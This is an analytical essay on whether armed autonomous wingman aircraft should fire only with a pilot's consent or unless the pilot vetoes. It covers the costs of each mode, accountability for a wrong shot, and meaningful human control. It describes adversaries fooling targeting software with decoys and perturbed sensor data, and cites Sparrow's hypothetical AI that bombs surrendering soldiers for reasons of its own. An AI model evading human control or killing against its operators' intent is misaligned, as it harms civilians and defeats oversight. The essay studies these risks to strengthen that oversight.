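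A veto has an advantage over consent when the link is weak but still working. Suppose a CCA makes 100 proposals, five of them wrong. The pilot judges all of them correctly, but one reply in five never arrives. Under consent, the pilot sends 95 approvals and 19 are lost, so the CCA takes 76 good shots and no bad ones. Under a veto, the pilot sends five objections and one is lost, so the CCA takes all 95 good shots and one bad one. Whether the 19 extra good shots justify the bad one depends on what the bad shot hits.

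The enemy also affects this exchange because it controls the jamming. If jamming took away the operator's veto and left no other control, an opponent could jam the link just as decoys or friendly fighters came into view, and the operator's warnings would not get through.

Permission given before the link fails is often a better answer to jamming. In September 2026 the Navy tested software that translates a human-made mission plan into instructions for an autonomous aircraft. The planners set the aircraft's roles, timing, "authorities and limitations", according to AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*, and an MQ-20 then carried out its part. The Navy presented this mainly as a way to reduce operators' workload and connect different aircraft, but a plan could also include permission to attack a particular radar site, which a CCA could use after losing its link. The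 method works less well against enemy fighters, because planners can't name a track that doesn't exist yet. They could only authorize attacks on a type of aircraft in an area, which leaves the choice of target to the software.

### One pilot and many proposals

The Air Force wants CCAs largely because it has too few crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022) argued that years of downsizing had left the service unable to decisively defeat China, and that autonomous CCAs could help make up for the lost capacity. If each pilot brings several armed CCAs, the pilot's attention may limit how many of the CCAs' missiles the team can use.

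Experiments on fan-out make this premise plausible, but it is still a forecast. In the October test, the F-22 pilot directed only one YFQ-44A. Lt. Gen. Cropsey, whose warning about overload Trevithick reported, wanted technology to help operators cope with the speed and scale of future combat, but he did not ask for aircraft to be allowed to fire without their approval.

A veto also doesn't give the pilot any more time. In the earlier example, the pilot could judge only one of four proposals in ten seconds under either mode. Consent blocked the other three shots, and a veto released them. The scale premise therefore supports a veto only if shots nobody has judged are good often enough to be worth taking.

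The Air Force could also add reviewers, for example by having an operator in a command aircraft review half the proposals while the F-22 pilot reviews the rest. This would require more links and a clear rule about who is responsible for which CCA, and CSIS favors keeping control with the mission leader when a mission needs quick adjustments. But unlike a veto, adding reviewers would increase the number of shots that a human had judged.

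### Rivals

Senior officials often describe military autonomy as a race. In a September speech, Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "We can buy almost anything in life, but we cannot buy time" (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). Later that month, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In December, Vincent reported that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Pilots at the base that tests the X-62A told Fortune they would not want to face AI-controlled aircraft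 unless the United States had its own.

These are reasons to build autonomous aircraft quickly. A fleet of CCAs that wait for consent would satisfy the pilots' wish, and neither Caine nor Hegseth said in those remarks that human approval slowed the United States down. The rivalry premise needs evidence that opponents will let their aircraft choose and attack targets alone, and that they will gain from it. Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly does this against ground targets, is some evidence that opponents will allow it. There is much less evidence that they will gain from it, at least in air combat.

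An opponent that removes human approval may also become easier to fool. Browne and colleagues cite research on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Rival programs trained to exploit its blind spots beat it in more than 97 percent of their games. In another experiment, subtle changes to radar images made software misclassify vehicles such as tanks up to 64 percent of the time. Neither test involved a fighter's sensors, but an air force that learned to make its own jets look friendly to the enemy's software, or the enemy's jets look hostile, would benefit if no human had to approve the shot.

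Veto supporters can answer that an enemy who fires first may win before anyone can use deception. That is a serious worry for the F-22 pilots but less so for the CCA, because air forces buy CCAs partly to take risks they would not ask of a pilot. If a CCA waits a few seconds too long, the air force loses money and firepower, but there is no pilot on board to be killed.

Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, told CNN in an interview carried by ABC17 News that the question is how fast a country chooses to, "or can afford not to", run with scissors. His phrase is fair to both sides, since a country can be hurt by its own haste or by an enemy's. Security experts in China and the United States have called for limits on military AI, according to The Straits Times. A limit on replacing consent with a veto would be hard to verify, though, because a CCA that waits for consent looks exactly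 like one that doesn't.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The speed and rivalry premises are already part of official military thinking. The revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg described in a report carried by NDTV, has a new chapter on the future that predicts a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

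Someone who monitors a system has a veto only if they can stop it, and Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear whether the writers meant a monitor who could. "Completely autonomous" goes further than a veto, and it follows from the speed premise if people really are too slow.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", although it doesn't provide any. It tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use.

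A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. The official did not promise that the practice would last.

In early April, President Trump made a broader promise, telling Time magazine that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, which he called a decision "that a president has to make" (Good Morning America, 2026). A president may decide to start an air campaign but will not approve each missile in it, so the remark leaves it largely unclear who should approve a CCA's shots.

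The new chapter is a forecast and does not require the Air Force to change how CCAs fire. The service updated its targeting doctrine on May 1 to include changes from the joint version. The summary of that update in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm, but not AI initiating actions.

### What the critics want

In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the armed services committees with the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. They argued that a human operator must decide to approve and engage each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment," and that no operator should be "reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations."

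The groups support military AI in general and say it can help forces move faster and protect their members. Their practical argument for a limit is that current systems are unreliable and opaque, and that some failures appear only in real conditions. They also argue on moral grounds that "the most consequential judgment in war" should remain a human act. Someone who holds this moral view could reject a veto even if the software made fewer mistakes than a pilot.

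Their standard is stricter than consent alone because it requires genuine judgment. A pilot who approves four shots in ten seconds after a glance at each is in the loop but has not met that standard. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, similarly told Small Wars Journal that oversight should be "meaningful rather than ceremonial."

Under this standard, CCAs would lose some chances to shoot, because they would have to hold their fire whenever the pilot had no time to judge a proposal properly. The letter doesn't discuss this case or defense against missiles. But the line it proposes is "whether or not to take a human life", and on that reading a CCA could destroy an incoming missile without approval, but not the fighter that launched it.

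### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It compares the two modes when the pilot can't review every proposal. Let:

- *p* be the chance that a proposed target is wrong
- *r* be the share of proposals that the pilot reviews in time
- *W* be the cost of a wrong shot
- *M* be the cost of missing a correct shot

If pilots review equally well in both modes, the proposals they review lead to the same shots, and only the unreviewed share, 1 − *r*, makes a difference. Under consent those proposals lapse. A fraction 1 − *p* of them were correct, so each unreviewed proposal costs (1 − *p*)*M* on average. Under a veto the CCA fires on all of them, and each costs *pW* on average. The extra cost of a veto, per proposal, is therefore:

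(1 − *r*)(*pW* − (1 − *p*)*M*)

A positive result means that consent does less harm. Suppose a wrong shot does 100 times as much harm as a missed one (*M*), 5 percent of proposals are wrong, and the pilot reviews 40 out of every 100. Of the 60 that remain, three are wrong and 57 are right. A veto lets the three wrong shots go ahead, for a total harm of 300*M*, while consent blocks the 57 right ones, for a total of 57*M*. If only 0.5 percent of proposals are wrong, a veto does less harm, with an average of 30*M* compared with almost 60*M* for consent.

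The two modes cost the same when *p* = *M* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

| Cost of a wrong shot compared with a missed one | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 50 percent |
| 10 times | About 9 percent |
| 100 times | About 1 percent |
| 1,000 times | About 0.1 percent |

The share of proposals that the pilot reviews doesn't appear in the break-even formula, so a busier pilot makes the choice of mode matter more but doesn't change which mode is better. If the software is wrong too often, adding CCAs strengthens the case for consent, because under a veto the aircraft would fire more shots that nobody had judged.

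The model also shows why defense against missiles differs from attacks on distant aircraft. Failing to stop an incoming missile may mean losing an F-22 and its pilot, while firing at a false alarm in an empty sky may waste only one missile. If *M* is ten times *W*, a veto has the lower expected loss until about 91 percent of alarms are false. Against a distant aircraft, a missed chance to fire may matter little if the CCA can propose the shot again 20 seconds later, but a wrong shot could destroy an airliner.

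### What the model leaves out

Above all, people may review less carefully under a veto, because doing nothing lets the shot go ahead. Let *c* be the share of wrong proposals that a reviewing pilot catches under consent, and *v* the share under a veto. If the pilot never rejects a correct target, a veto causes additional harm of *rp*(*c* − *v*)*W*.

This can reverse the result even when the software is very accurate. Suppose that 0.5 percent of proposals are wrong, *W* is still 100 times *M*, and the pilot reviews 80 out of every 100 proposals. With equally good review, a veto reduces the total loss by about 10*M* per 100 proposals. But if the pilot catches 90 percent of the wrong targets under consent and only 50 percent under a veto, the weaker review adds 16*M*, and consent has the lower total loss. It is unknown how much worse, if at all, CCA pilots would review under a veto, and pilots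 who are used to approving everything would catch few errors under consent too.

Advice from Search, the CCA test pilot, is another reason to expect weaker vetoes. He wants operators to judge surprising behavior on its merits, since it may be correct. That makes sense for an unexpected turn, but a pilot who gives the software the benefit of the doubt may hesitate to veto an unexpected shot until it is too late. If the shot required consent, the aircraft would not fire while the pilot hesitated.

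The model also treats *p* as a fixed number, though the enemy will try to raise it. Software that chose the wrong target once in 200 proposals on a test range might do so once in 10 against a new decoy. If every CCA runs the same software, the decoy may fool all of them at once, and the Air Force may learn this only after several wrong shots.

Two other omitted factors favor a veto. Under a veto, a pilot who checks the most doubtful tracks first leaves mostly good proposals unreviewed, so the error rate among those proposals is lower than *p*. A missed shot can also be much worse than a wasted opportunity if the enemy aircraft goes on to kill someone.

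An air force can't use the break-even rate alone to decide how many errors are acceptable. At 1 percent, about five of every 500 unreviewed shots would be at the wrong aircraft. In the model, the value of the other 495 shots offsets those errors, but an air force, its allies or the public might still find them unacceptable. Critics who regard the decision to kill as a human responsibility would not accept that *W* and *M* can be measured on the same scale.

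No public figure exists for *p*. The Air Force could estimate it by flying CCAs under consent against a mix of real aircraft and decoys, recording every proposal, and checking afterward what each target was. It would have to check approved proposals as well as rejected ones, since a careless pilot approves the errors too.

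## Who is accountable under each mode

If air forces use CCAs in war, one will probably shoot down the wrong aircraft eventually. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary and once a human rights lawyer, said that the laws of war were clear enough and that the harder question was whom to hold accountable when a weapon's actions violated them. According to Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?* (2024), he named the user, designer, tester and someone in the chain of command as candidates, and called for a discussion. No public American policy appears to have settled this since, and in September 2026 Search, the CCA test pilot, was still asking for guidance on what operators are responsible for.

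### Four kinds of accountability

To convict someone of a crime, a court must find that that particular person committed it, usually with a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, so a pilot who honestly believes that an airliner is an enemy bomber has not intentionally attacked civilians. Some other war crimes judges have accepted recklessness, or seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. The United States has not joined the ICC and tries its own troops under military law, which also covers lesser offenses such as negligent homicide, for which ordinary carelessness can be enough. A mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would usually fall under military law alone, because war crimes law mostly protects civilians and enemies who can no longer fight.

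Military discipline requires less proof than criminal prosecution and brings lighter penalties, such as a reprimand, a fine or the loss of flying duties. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training in Afghanistan, killing four. The Air Force dropped its manslaughter charges, found him guilty of dereliction of duty in a disciplinary proceeding, and fined him about $5,700. After American F-15s shot down two Army helicopters in 1994, a court-martial acquitted the only officer tried, a crew member on a radar aircraft. The Air Force later barred both F-15 pilots, among others, from flying duties for three years.

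A state can owe compensation even if none of its people committed a crime. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, but never accepted legal liability.

Moral blame depends on whether a person knew, or should have known, what might happen and had a fair chance to prevent it. A person can deserve blame without a court ruling, even for something legal. The public can also blame people who don't deserve it.

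### One wrong shot

In this invented case, two F-22s and four CCAs are patrolling off an enemy coast. The pilot of the lead F-22 commands the mission, and the pilot of the other F-22 is the CCAs' operator. A civilian cargo plane with five people aboard and a broken transponder takes off from an airport that shares its runway with an enemy air base. The mission software labels the plane hostile, and CCA 2 fires one missile at it, killing all five people.

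Three weeks earlier, the company that writes the mission software had released an update that gave more weight to where an aircraft took off. In the company's tests, the new version mislabeled 4 percent of transport planes leaving shared airports, up from 1 percent.

| Person | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controlled CCA 2 when it fired | The "hostile" label. A further screen, which the operator did not open, showed a slow aircraft on an airline route |
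| Mission commander | Chose the patrol area | That civilian flights used the airport |
| Commander who set the rules of engagement | Allowed attacks on any aircraft that left an enemy base and did not answer a coded query | That the base shared its runway with civilians |
| Officials who approved the weapon | Accepted the update and did not tell squadrons about the test result | The 4 percent error rate |
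| Developer | Wrote the update and reported the test result to the government | The 4 percent error rate |

Some people knew about the error rate and others knew that the CCAs would patrol near a shared airport, but nobody knew both.

### The state and the software company

The mode makes little difference to the state's liability, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when a soldier disobeys orders. Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako argues in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, that a weapon's unpredictable actions are difficult to attribute to a state when no human specifically directed them. That seems wrong for a CCA, because American officers send it to fight.

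It is harder to show that the state broke the law. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, but a reasonable mistake can be lawful. Verification under the rules of engagement in this case looks weak, because a cargo plane with a broken transponder could meet both of their tests.

The families of the five might get nothing through the courts even if the violation was clear. Mako cites state immunity and classified evidence as obstacles. Relatives of some of the Vincennes' victims sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's air defense system. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992, partly because American law excludes claims over wartime combat. Lawyers have since contested how far that exclusion protects companies, including before the Supreme Court. If the missile had hit a friendly aircraft, the crew's families would have faced other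 barriers. American service members generally can't sue their own government over injuries in service, and NATO members have agreed not to seek compensation from each other when their troops die on duty.

The developer has a further protection, the government contractor defense. The Supreme Court set out its terms in 1988, after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned because he could not open an escape hatch. A company that supplies the military with equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

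- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment met them, and
- the company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The developer in this case gave the warning. If it had withheld the test result, it would probably lose the defense. It is less certain whether the specifications are precise enough. The Air Force can specify exactly how mission software exchanges data with an aircraft, but it may be able to set only a target for how often the software should recognize a cargo plane. If the software learned that skill from examples, nobody wrote down the rule it uses. A court could find that the government approved a result and left the design to the company.

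The defense gives companies a good reason to disclose problems. It also moves responsibility toward the officials who receive the disclosure, because they now know about the danger and can act on it.

### If the operator consented

Suppose CCA 2 had to wait for the operator's consent to fire, and the operator gave it. The Air Force says CCAs work this way today. Mako's second article, *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026), describes two of the competing mission programs as proposing actions without authorizing lethal force. He calls them "human-on-the-loop", but by his description a human must consent to the shot itself.

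The operator could have prevented the deaths by opening the additional screen, asking the command aircraft about civilian traffic, or doing nothing. A war crimes charge would almost certainly fail, because the operator believed the plane was hostile. A charge of negligent homicide or dereliction of duty would depend on whether a reasonably careful pilot would have looked further.

A pilot on a quiet patrol who had a minute to decide but approved the shot after one second would be careless. The pilot in the earlier example, who faced four proposals in ten seconds, could still have let three of them lapse. But if the squadron had trained its pilots to approve whatever the software proposed, its commanders would share the fault. Mako cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza took about 20 seconds on average to approve an AI-generated target, with an error rate of about 10 percent.

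CCAs may also raise the standard of care expected of pilots. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) that aircraft like the FQ-44 can give pilots more information and more time to think. Because the law requires attackers to use the information reasonably available to them, he expects pilots with more information to be held to a higher standard. A misjudgment that was excusable in a confused fight could become a failure of diligence. He calls this the accountability paradox.

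This argument is persuasive for the quiet patrol but less so for a crowded fight, where the same four CCAs may send the pilot more proposals than anyone could read. Information that sits on a further screen for five seconds is hardly available to the pilot, even though the aircraft's computer has it. Khachatryan recognizes that supervising several aircraft can make contaminated data hard to notice. A fair court would ask what this operator could have read in time.

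The mission commander could have kept the CCAs away from the airline route, and the commander who set the rules could have demanded better evidence. Both could face discipline for negligence. The officials and the developer are better protected because they can argue that a person made a separate decision after the update and before the deaths.

Under consent, responsibility falls mainly on the operator, and also on the commander if the commander's rules made the mistake likely. The officials and the developer bear less of it, even though only they knew about the error rate.

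### If the operator could only veto

Suppose instead that CCA 2 announced it would fire in ten seconds unless the operator objected, and the operator did nothing. Criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. An operator has a duty to supervise, so the question is whether this one could have stopped the shot.

Three cases would look the same from outside the cockpit but differ in accountability. An operator who read the proposal and agreed with it is in much the same position as one who consented. An operator who had doubts but hesitated may have been negligent. An operator who never saw the message because an enemy missile was approaching the F-22 could hardly have prevented anything, and a charge would probably fail.

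Suppose the commander who set the rules of engagement allowed the veto setting, which treats silence as permission to fire, and the mission commander switched it on. Both knew that pilots get too busy to read messages. A prosecutor could argue that they had been reckless if they had also known about the error rate, but the officials had not told them.

The officials seem more to blame here than they do under consent. They knew that the software mislabeled transport planes, and they approved its use in a mode where the aircraft would shoot down a mislabeled plane whenever the operator was distracted. They could not assume that a person would check every label before the aircraft fired.

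When an aircraft may act unless its operator vetoes the action, responsibility falls mainly on the people who chose or approved that setting. The operator bears less, and their share depends on how much chance they had to object. If the setting arrived as the default in a software update and nobody deliberately chose it, almost no one could be left with much responsibility.

### If nobody could stop the shot

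Suppose the mission commander authorizes the CCAs to attack anything hostile that leaves the base during the next ten minutes, and jamming then cuts the link. An operator who entered the order correctly and could not change it would be hard to find guilty or negligent under any doctrine.

The mission commander could have excluded the airline route or shortened the ten minutes. An international political declaration holds commanders to a standard of "appropriate care" when they deploy such systems. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests that this means making a conscious decision for the particular situation, informed by the system's function, the commander's training on it, the target and the surroundings. This commander knew about the surroundings but not about the flaw in the software, and so could meet only part of that standard.

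Lawyers often turn to command responsibility in such cases. Under this doctrine, commanders are criminally liable if forces under their effective control commit crimes, they knew or should have known about the crimes, and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Mako writes that the doctrine "fails when applied to" autonomous weapons because it was designed for people, but later recommends it as a key mechanism. Khachatryan notes in a Lieber Institute article that a pilot supervising CCAs has something resembling effective control over them.

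Mako's first answer seems right under current doctrine. Software cannot commit a crime, so the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent. The doctrine could still apply to a general who knew that human operators were deliberately sending CCAs after civilians. For a mistake like this one, prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally reckless or negligent in giving the order. The White House memorandum on military AI says that commanders remain accountable at every level, but in a passage about civil liberties and privacy.

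The officials who approved the weapon are easier to identify in this mode than in the other two, because a CCA that picks its own targets normally needs senior review and specific people would have signed the approval. But they would have approved a whole type of aircraft months earlier, based on test results that might have looked acceptable. That makes a criminal conviction very unlikely, though they could still be reprimanded or resign.

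When nobody can stop the shot, responsibility falls mainly on the commander who gave the broad order and on those who let the aircraft carry it out. The case for criminal guilt is weakest in this mode, because everyone made general decisions in advance and nobody had the particular target in mind. This does not protect anyone who uses a CCA to kill civilians on purpose. A commander who orders it to attack everything in an airline corridor, knowing that airliners are there, could be guilty in any mode.

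### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that the thinning can go all the way. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so neither can fairly answer for all of it. He called this the responsibility gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar idea to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft whose artificial intelligence knowingly bombs soldiers who are surrendering, for reasons of its own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

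1. A side may use a weapon in war only if some person can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. Programmers can't fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. Commanders can't either, if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine can't answer for them, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

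Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that respect for even an enemy soldier requires someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders don't fully control them, but who are too young to be blamed.

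The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply to Sparrow. International law makes it a crime to recruit young children as soldiers, so an adult can be guilty whatever the child goes on to do. A state could similarly punish an officer for fielding a CCA without adequate testing. Sparrow could correctly answer that this punishes the deployment and still leaves nobody responsible for the deaths, but the threat of punishment would give officers a strong reason to prevent those deaths.

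Sparrow's second and third premises fit current CCAs poorly. The weapons he had in mind form their own goals and learn from experience in ways that soon make them unpredictable. CCA mission software comes in tested versions, and no public information indicates that it revises its own goals in flight. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unreliable, the officer who orders its use can answer for the result, as with artillery shells that may land off target. A weapon with a known 4 percent error rate is much closer to the artillery case than to a weapon that forms its own goals.

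The accountability gap that CCAs are more likely to open arises when different people each hold part of the relevant knowledge and nobody combines it. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* recounts a warning from Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, who feared a "responsibility vacuum" because the interactions inside modern weapons may be too complex for commanders, programmers or manufacturers to understand individually. The cargo plane case involves no such complexity, since one email from the officials to the squadron might have prevented it.

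Sparrow also expected speed and jamming to push armed forces into dropping human approval. He wrote that even a fighter pilot who makes the final decision might rely on a computer that turns sensor data into icons marked friend or foe, and he asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the icon is wrong. The F-22 pilot who approves an attack on a red symbol is in nearly the same position.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for a prestigious office, even without any other causal link to its actions. Navies already do something similar when they relieve a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep.

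Having an officer agree to take the blame works well when the penalty is resignation or loss of command, but badly when it is prison, because that agreement doesn't make the officer guilty. Sparrow had already objected that punishing officers for what they could not control would be a grave injustice. Ambitious officers might also have little real choice about accepting such a post.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. This fits the cargo plane case well, since five people or groups contributed to the deaths and a fair judgment would give each some of the blame. But sharing responsibility works much better for moral blame than for criminal guilt, because criminal courts don't add the shares together. If each person was only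 slightly careless, a prosecutor may be unable to convict anyone, however serious the combined failure was.

### Blame for the nearest human

The public may assign blame before anyone has worked out how responsibility is divided. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents in automated systems and found that blame tended to fall on the human operators, even when they had limited control. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

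At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early news coverage focused on human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The press blamed the pilots, who had made serious mistakes, but the manufacturer already knew the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

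Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognize the woman, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Attention soon shifted to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Her account of how regulators certify autopilots applies closely to a veto. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed by that standard. A CCA that gave its operator the full ten seconds to object would also have worked as specified, and an investigator who checked only the specification would conclude that the operator failed.

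A mission commander may have a nominal veto and the controls to use it, but could easily lack the time to read the proposal, the details behind the label or any real freedom to object. Kendall said in December 2023 that people could supervise AI in combat, but "If you try to intervene, you're going to lose," Breaking Defense reported. A commander who hears that from the service's leadership and then fails to veto a bad shot would have some reason to feel unfairly blamed.

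Accountability also depends on who chose the veto mode. A mission commander who switched it on knowing there would be no time to use the veto exercised real control and can fairly answer for that choice, but a commander who received the setting from headquarters did not have that control. Requiring consent can also create a crumple zone, where an operator takes the blame for an outcome they had little control over. This is perhaps worse than under a veto, because a hurried approval leaves a record of someone pressing the button.

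Elish's evidence is limited to a few accidents, which she examined in depth, and she did not measure how often the wrong party is blamed. She wrote about public perceptions, mostly American, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before most of the public heard of the case, and the technicians were not blamed.

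The military record is also mixed. The only officer tried for the 1994 helicopter shootdown was not one of the pilots who fired. No member of the Vincennes' crew faced a court-martial, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his service in command. An armed force may protect its operators and blame nobody, which would be no better for the victims' families.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

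Kendall told Breaking Defense that American policy was to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Neither that phrase nor the directive's standard of human judgment defines when a human's control is real. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper that discusses their framework, similarly warns that involving a human doesn't guarantee effective control over systems that work faster and on a larger scale than people can.

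Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. One test is to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. A system that tracks whether an aircraft is an enemy would fire at an enemy bomber but hold fire if the same radar track belonged to a cargo plane.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the background because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, the mission software in the cargo plane case gives too much weight to the airfield, which usually but not always indicates an enemy.

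Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed the system or works with it understood it well enough to answer for it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of physicians that borrows the framework, quotes the requirement that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on that person's part. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver who cannot control the car when it crashes is still responsible for choosing to drink. Operators likewise have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

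| Mode | Does the team track the right facts? | Can anyone trace the shot to a person who understood it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only if the operator has time to look past the label | To the operator, if the operator knew how the software could fail |
| Veto | Only if the operator notices the proposal and looks past the label in time | To whoever chose the setting, if that person knew about the error rate |
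| No human can intervene | Only if the software is right or the commander's limits keep civilians out | To the commander or officials, if they knew both the software and the place |

All three modes fail the tracking condition in this case, because the software was wrong and no human corrected it. Tracing probably fails too, because the developer and the officials understood the flaw and the commanders understood the airport, but no one understood both. If the officials had warned the mission commander, the result would change, because the commander could then have excluded the airline route or fairly been held accountable for not doing so.

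Whether the two conditions are met depends on more than which of the three modes is used. A CCA that automatically shoots down missiles over an empty sea, within limits set by a commander who knows its error rate, might meet both, while a pilot who approves four labels in ten seconds without knowing what they are based on probably meets neither. Consent makes tracking easier because it adds a chance to catch an error before the missile is launched, but only an informed operator can use that chance.

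The framework sets no fixed level of reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not be perfect and that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. People who agree with both of the framework's conditions could still disagree about whether 4 percent is acceptable for a label that may lead to a missile shot.

### What the records must show

Each of these judgments requires evidence of who authorized what. In a Lieber Institute article, Khachatryan calls for tamper-evident records of the software version, the sensor data sent to the pilot, the times of cues and warnings, and any overrides or hesitations. The table adapts his list and the record-keeping rule in Kelly's Senate bill to the cargo plane case.

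| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether CCA 2 was running the update, and whether silence meant hold or fire |
| Who held control, and who chose the mode | Which person had the duty to supervise, and who decided what silence would mean |
| The authorization and its limits | Whether the cargo plane fell inside the order that a human gave |
| What the display showed, and when | Whether the operator could have seen the speed and the airline route |
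| Each approval, objection or lapse, with its time | Whether the operator took one second or thirty |
| Whether each message arrived | Whether the operator had any chance to respond |
| Sensor readings behind the label | Why the software called the plane hostile |

A system that acts unless the operator vetoes it needs better records than one that waits for consent. An approval leaves a time stamp, but the absence of a veto could mean that the operator agreed, hesitated or never saw the message. If the operator is an F-22 pilot, a log showing that the message reached the display at 10:04:07, together with the aircraft's own record that the pilot was turning hard to escape a missile at that moment, would make it much more likely that the pilot never saw the message. Eye-tracking equipment could also help, though it could show only where the pilot looked and not what the pilot decided.

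Records also can't show a human decision where none was made. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that designers determine where humans exercise judgment in a drone swarm before it flies. If four CCAs combine their readings into one label, it matters whether all four must agree, a majority is enough, or three follow a leader. Under the last rule, an enemy can deceive the whole group by deceiving the leader. Oktenli wants legal reviewers to be able to identify where a human makes a judgment in each mode.

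He also points out that a perfect log can contain false information. If an enemy spends weeks feeding distorted data to a team's sensors, the records will be consistent but wrong. In the cargo plane case, investigators would need outside evidence, such as the airport's departure list and civilian radar data, to learn that the "hostile" aircraft was a scheduled flight.

The records could be difficult to obtain. If the enemy shot down CCA 2 an hour later, its log would be lost at sea. The F-22 or the command aircraft should therefore keep copies of the authorization and the messages, which take up little space compared with raw radar data. In *Compliance by Design II*, also for the Lieber Institute (2026), Mako notes that proprietary algorithms limit what government reviewers can examine, and that rapid updates make it hard to keep auditable records current. The Air Force would need to archive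 every software version it flew, in a form engineers could rerun with the same sensor data.

The most useful evidence in this case would come from records kept on the ground. The developer's test report, the officials' decision to accept the update, and the absence of any message to the squadron would show who knew about the error rate and what they did about it. The U.S. Senate bill would also let operators report doubts about a system's reliability or displays without fear of reprisal. If a pilot in another squadron had reported a mislabeled transport plane a week before the shot, the officials could no longer dismiss the 4 percent error rate as only a laboratory result, and a prosecutor would have a much stronger case that they ignored a known danger.
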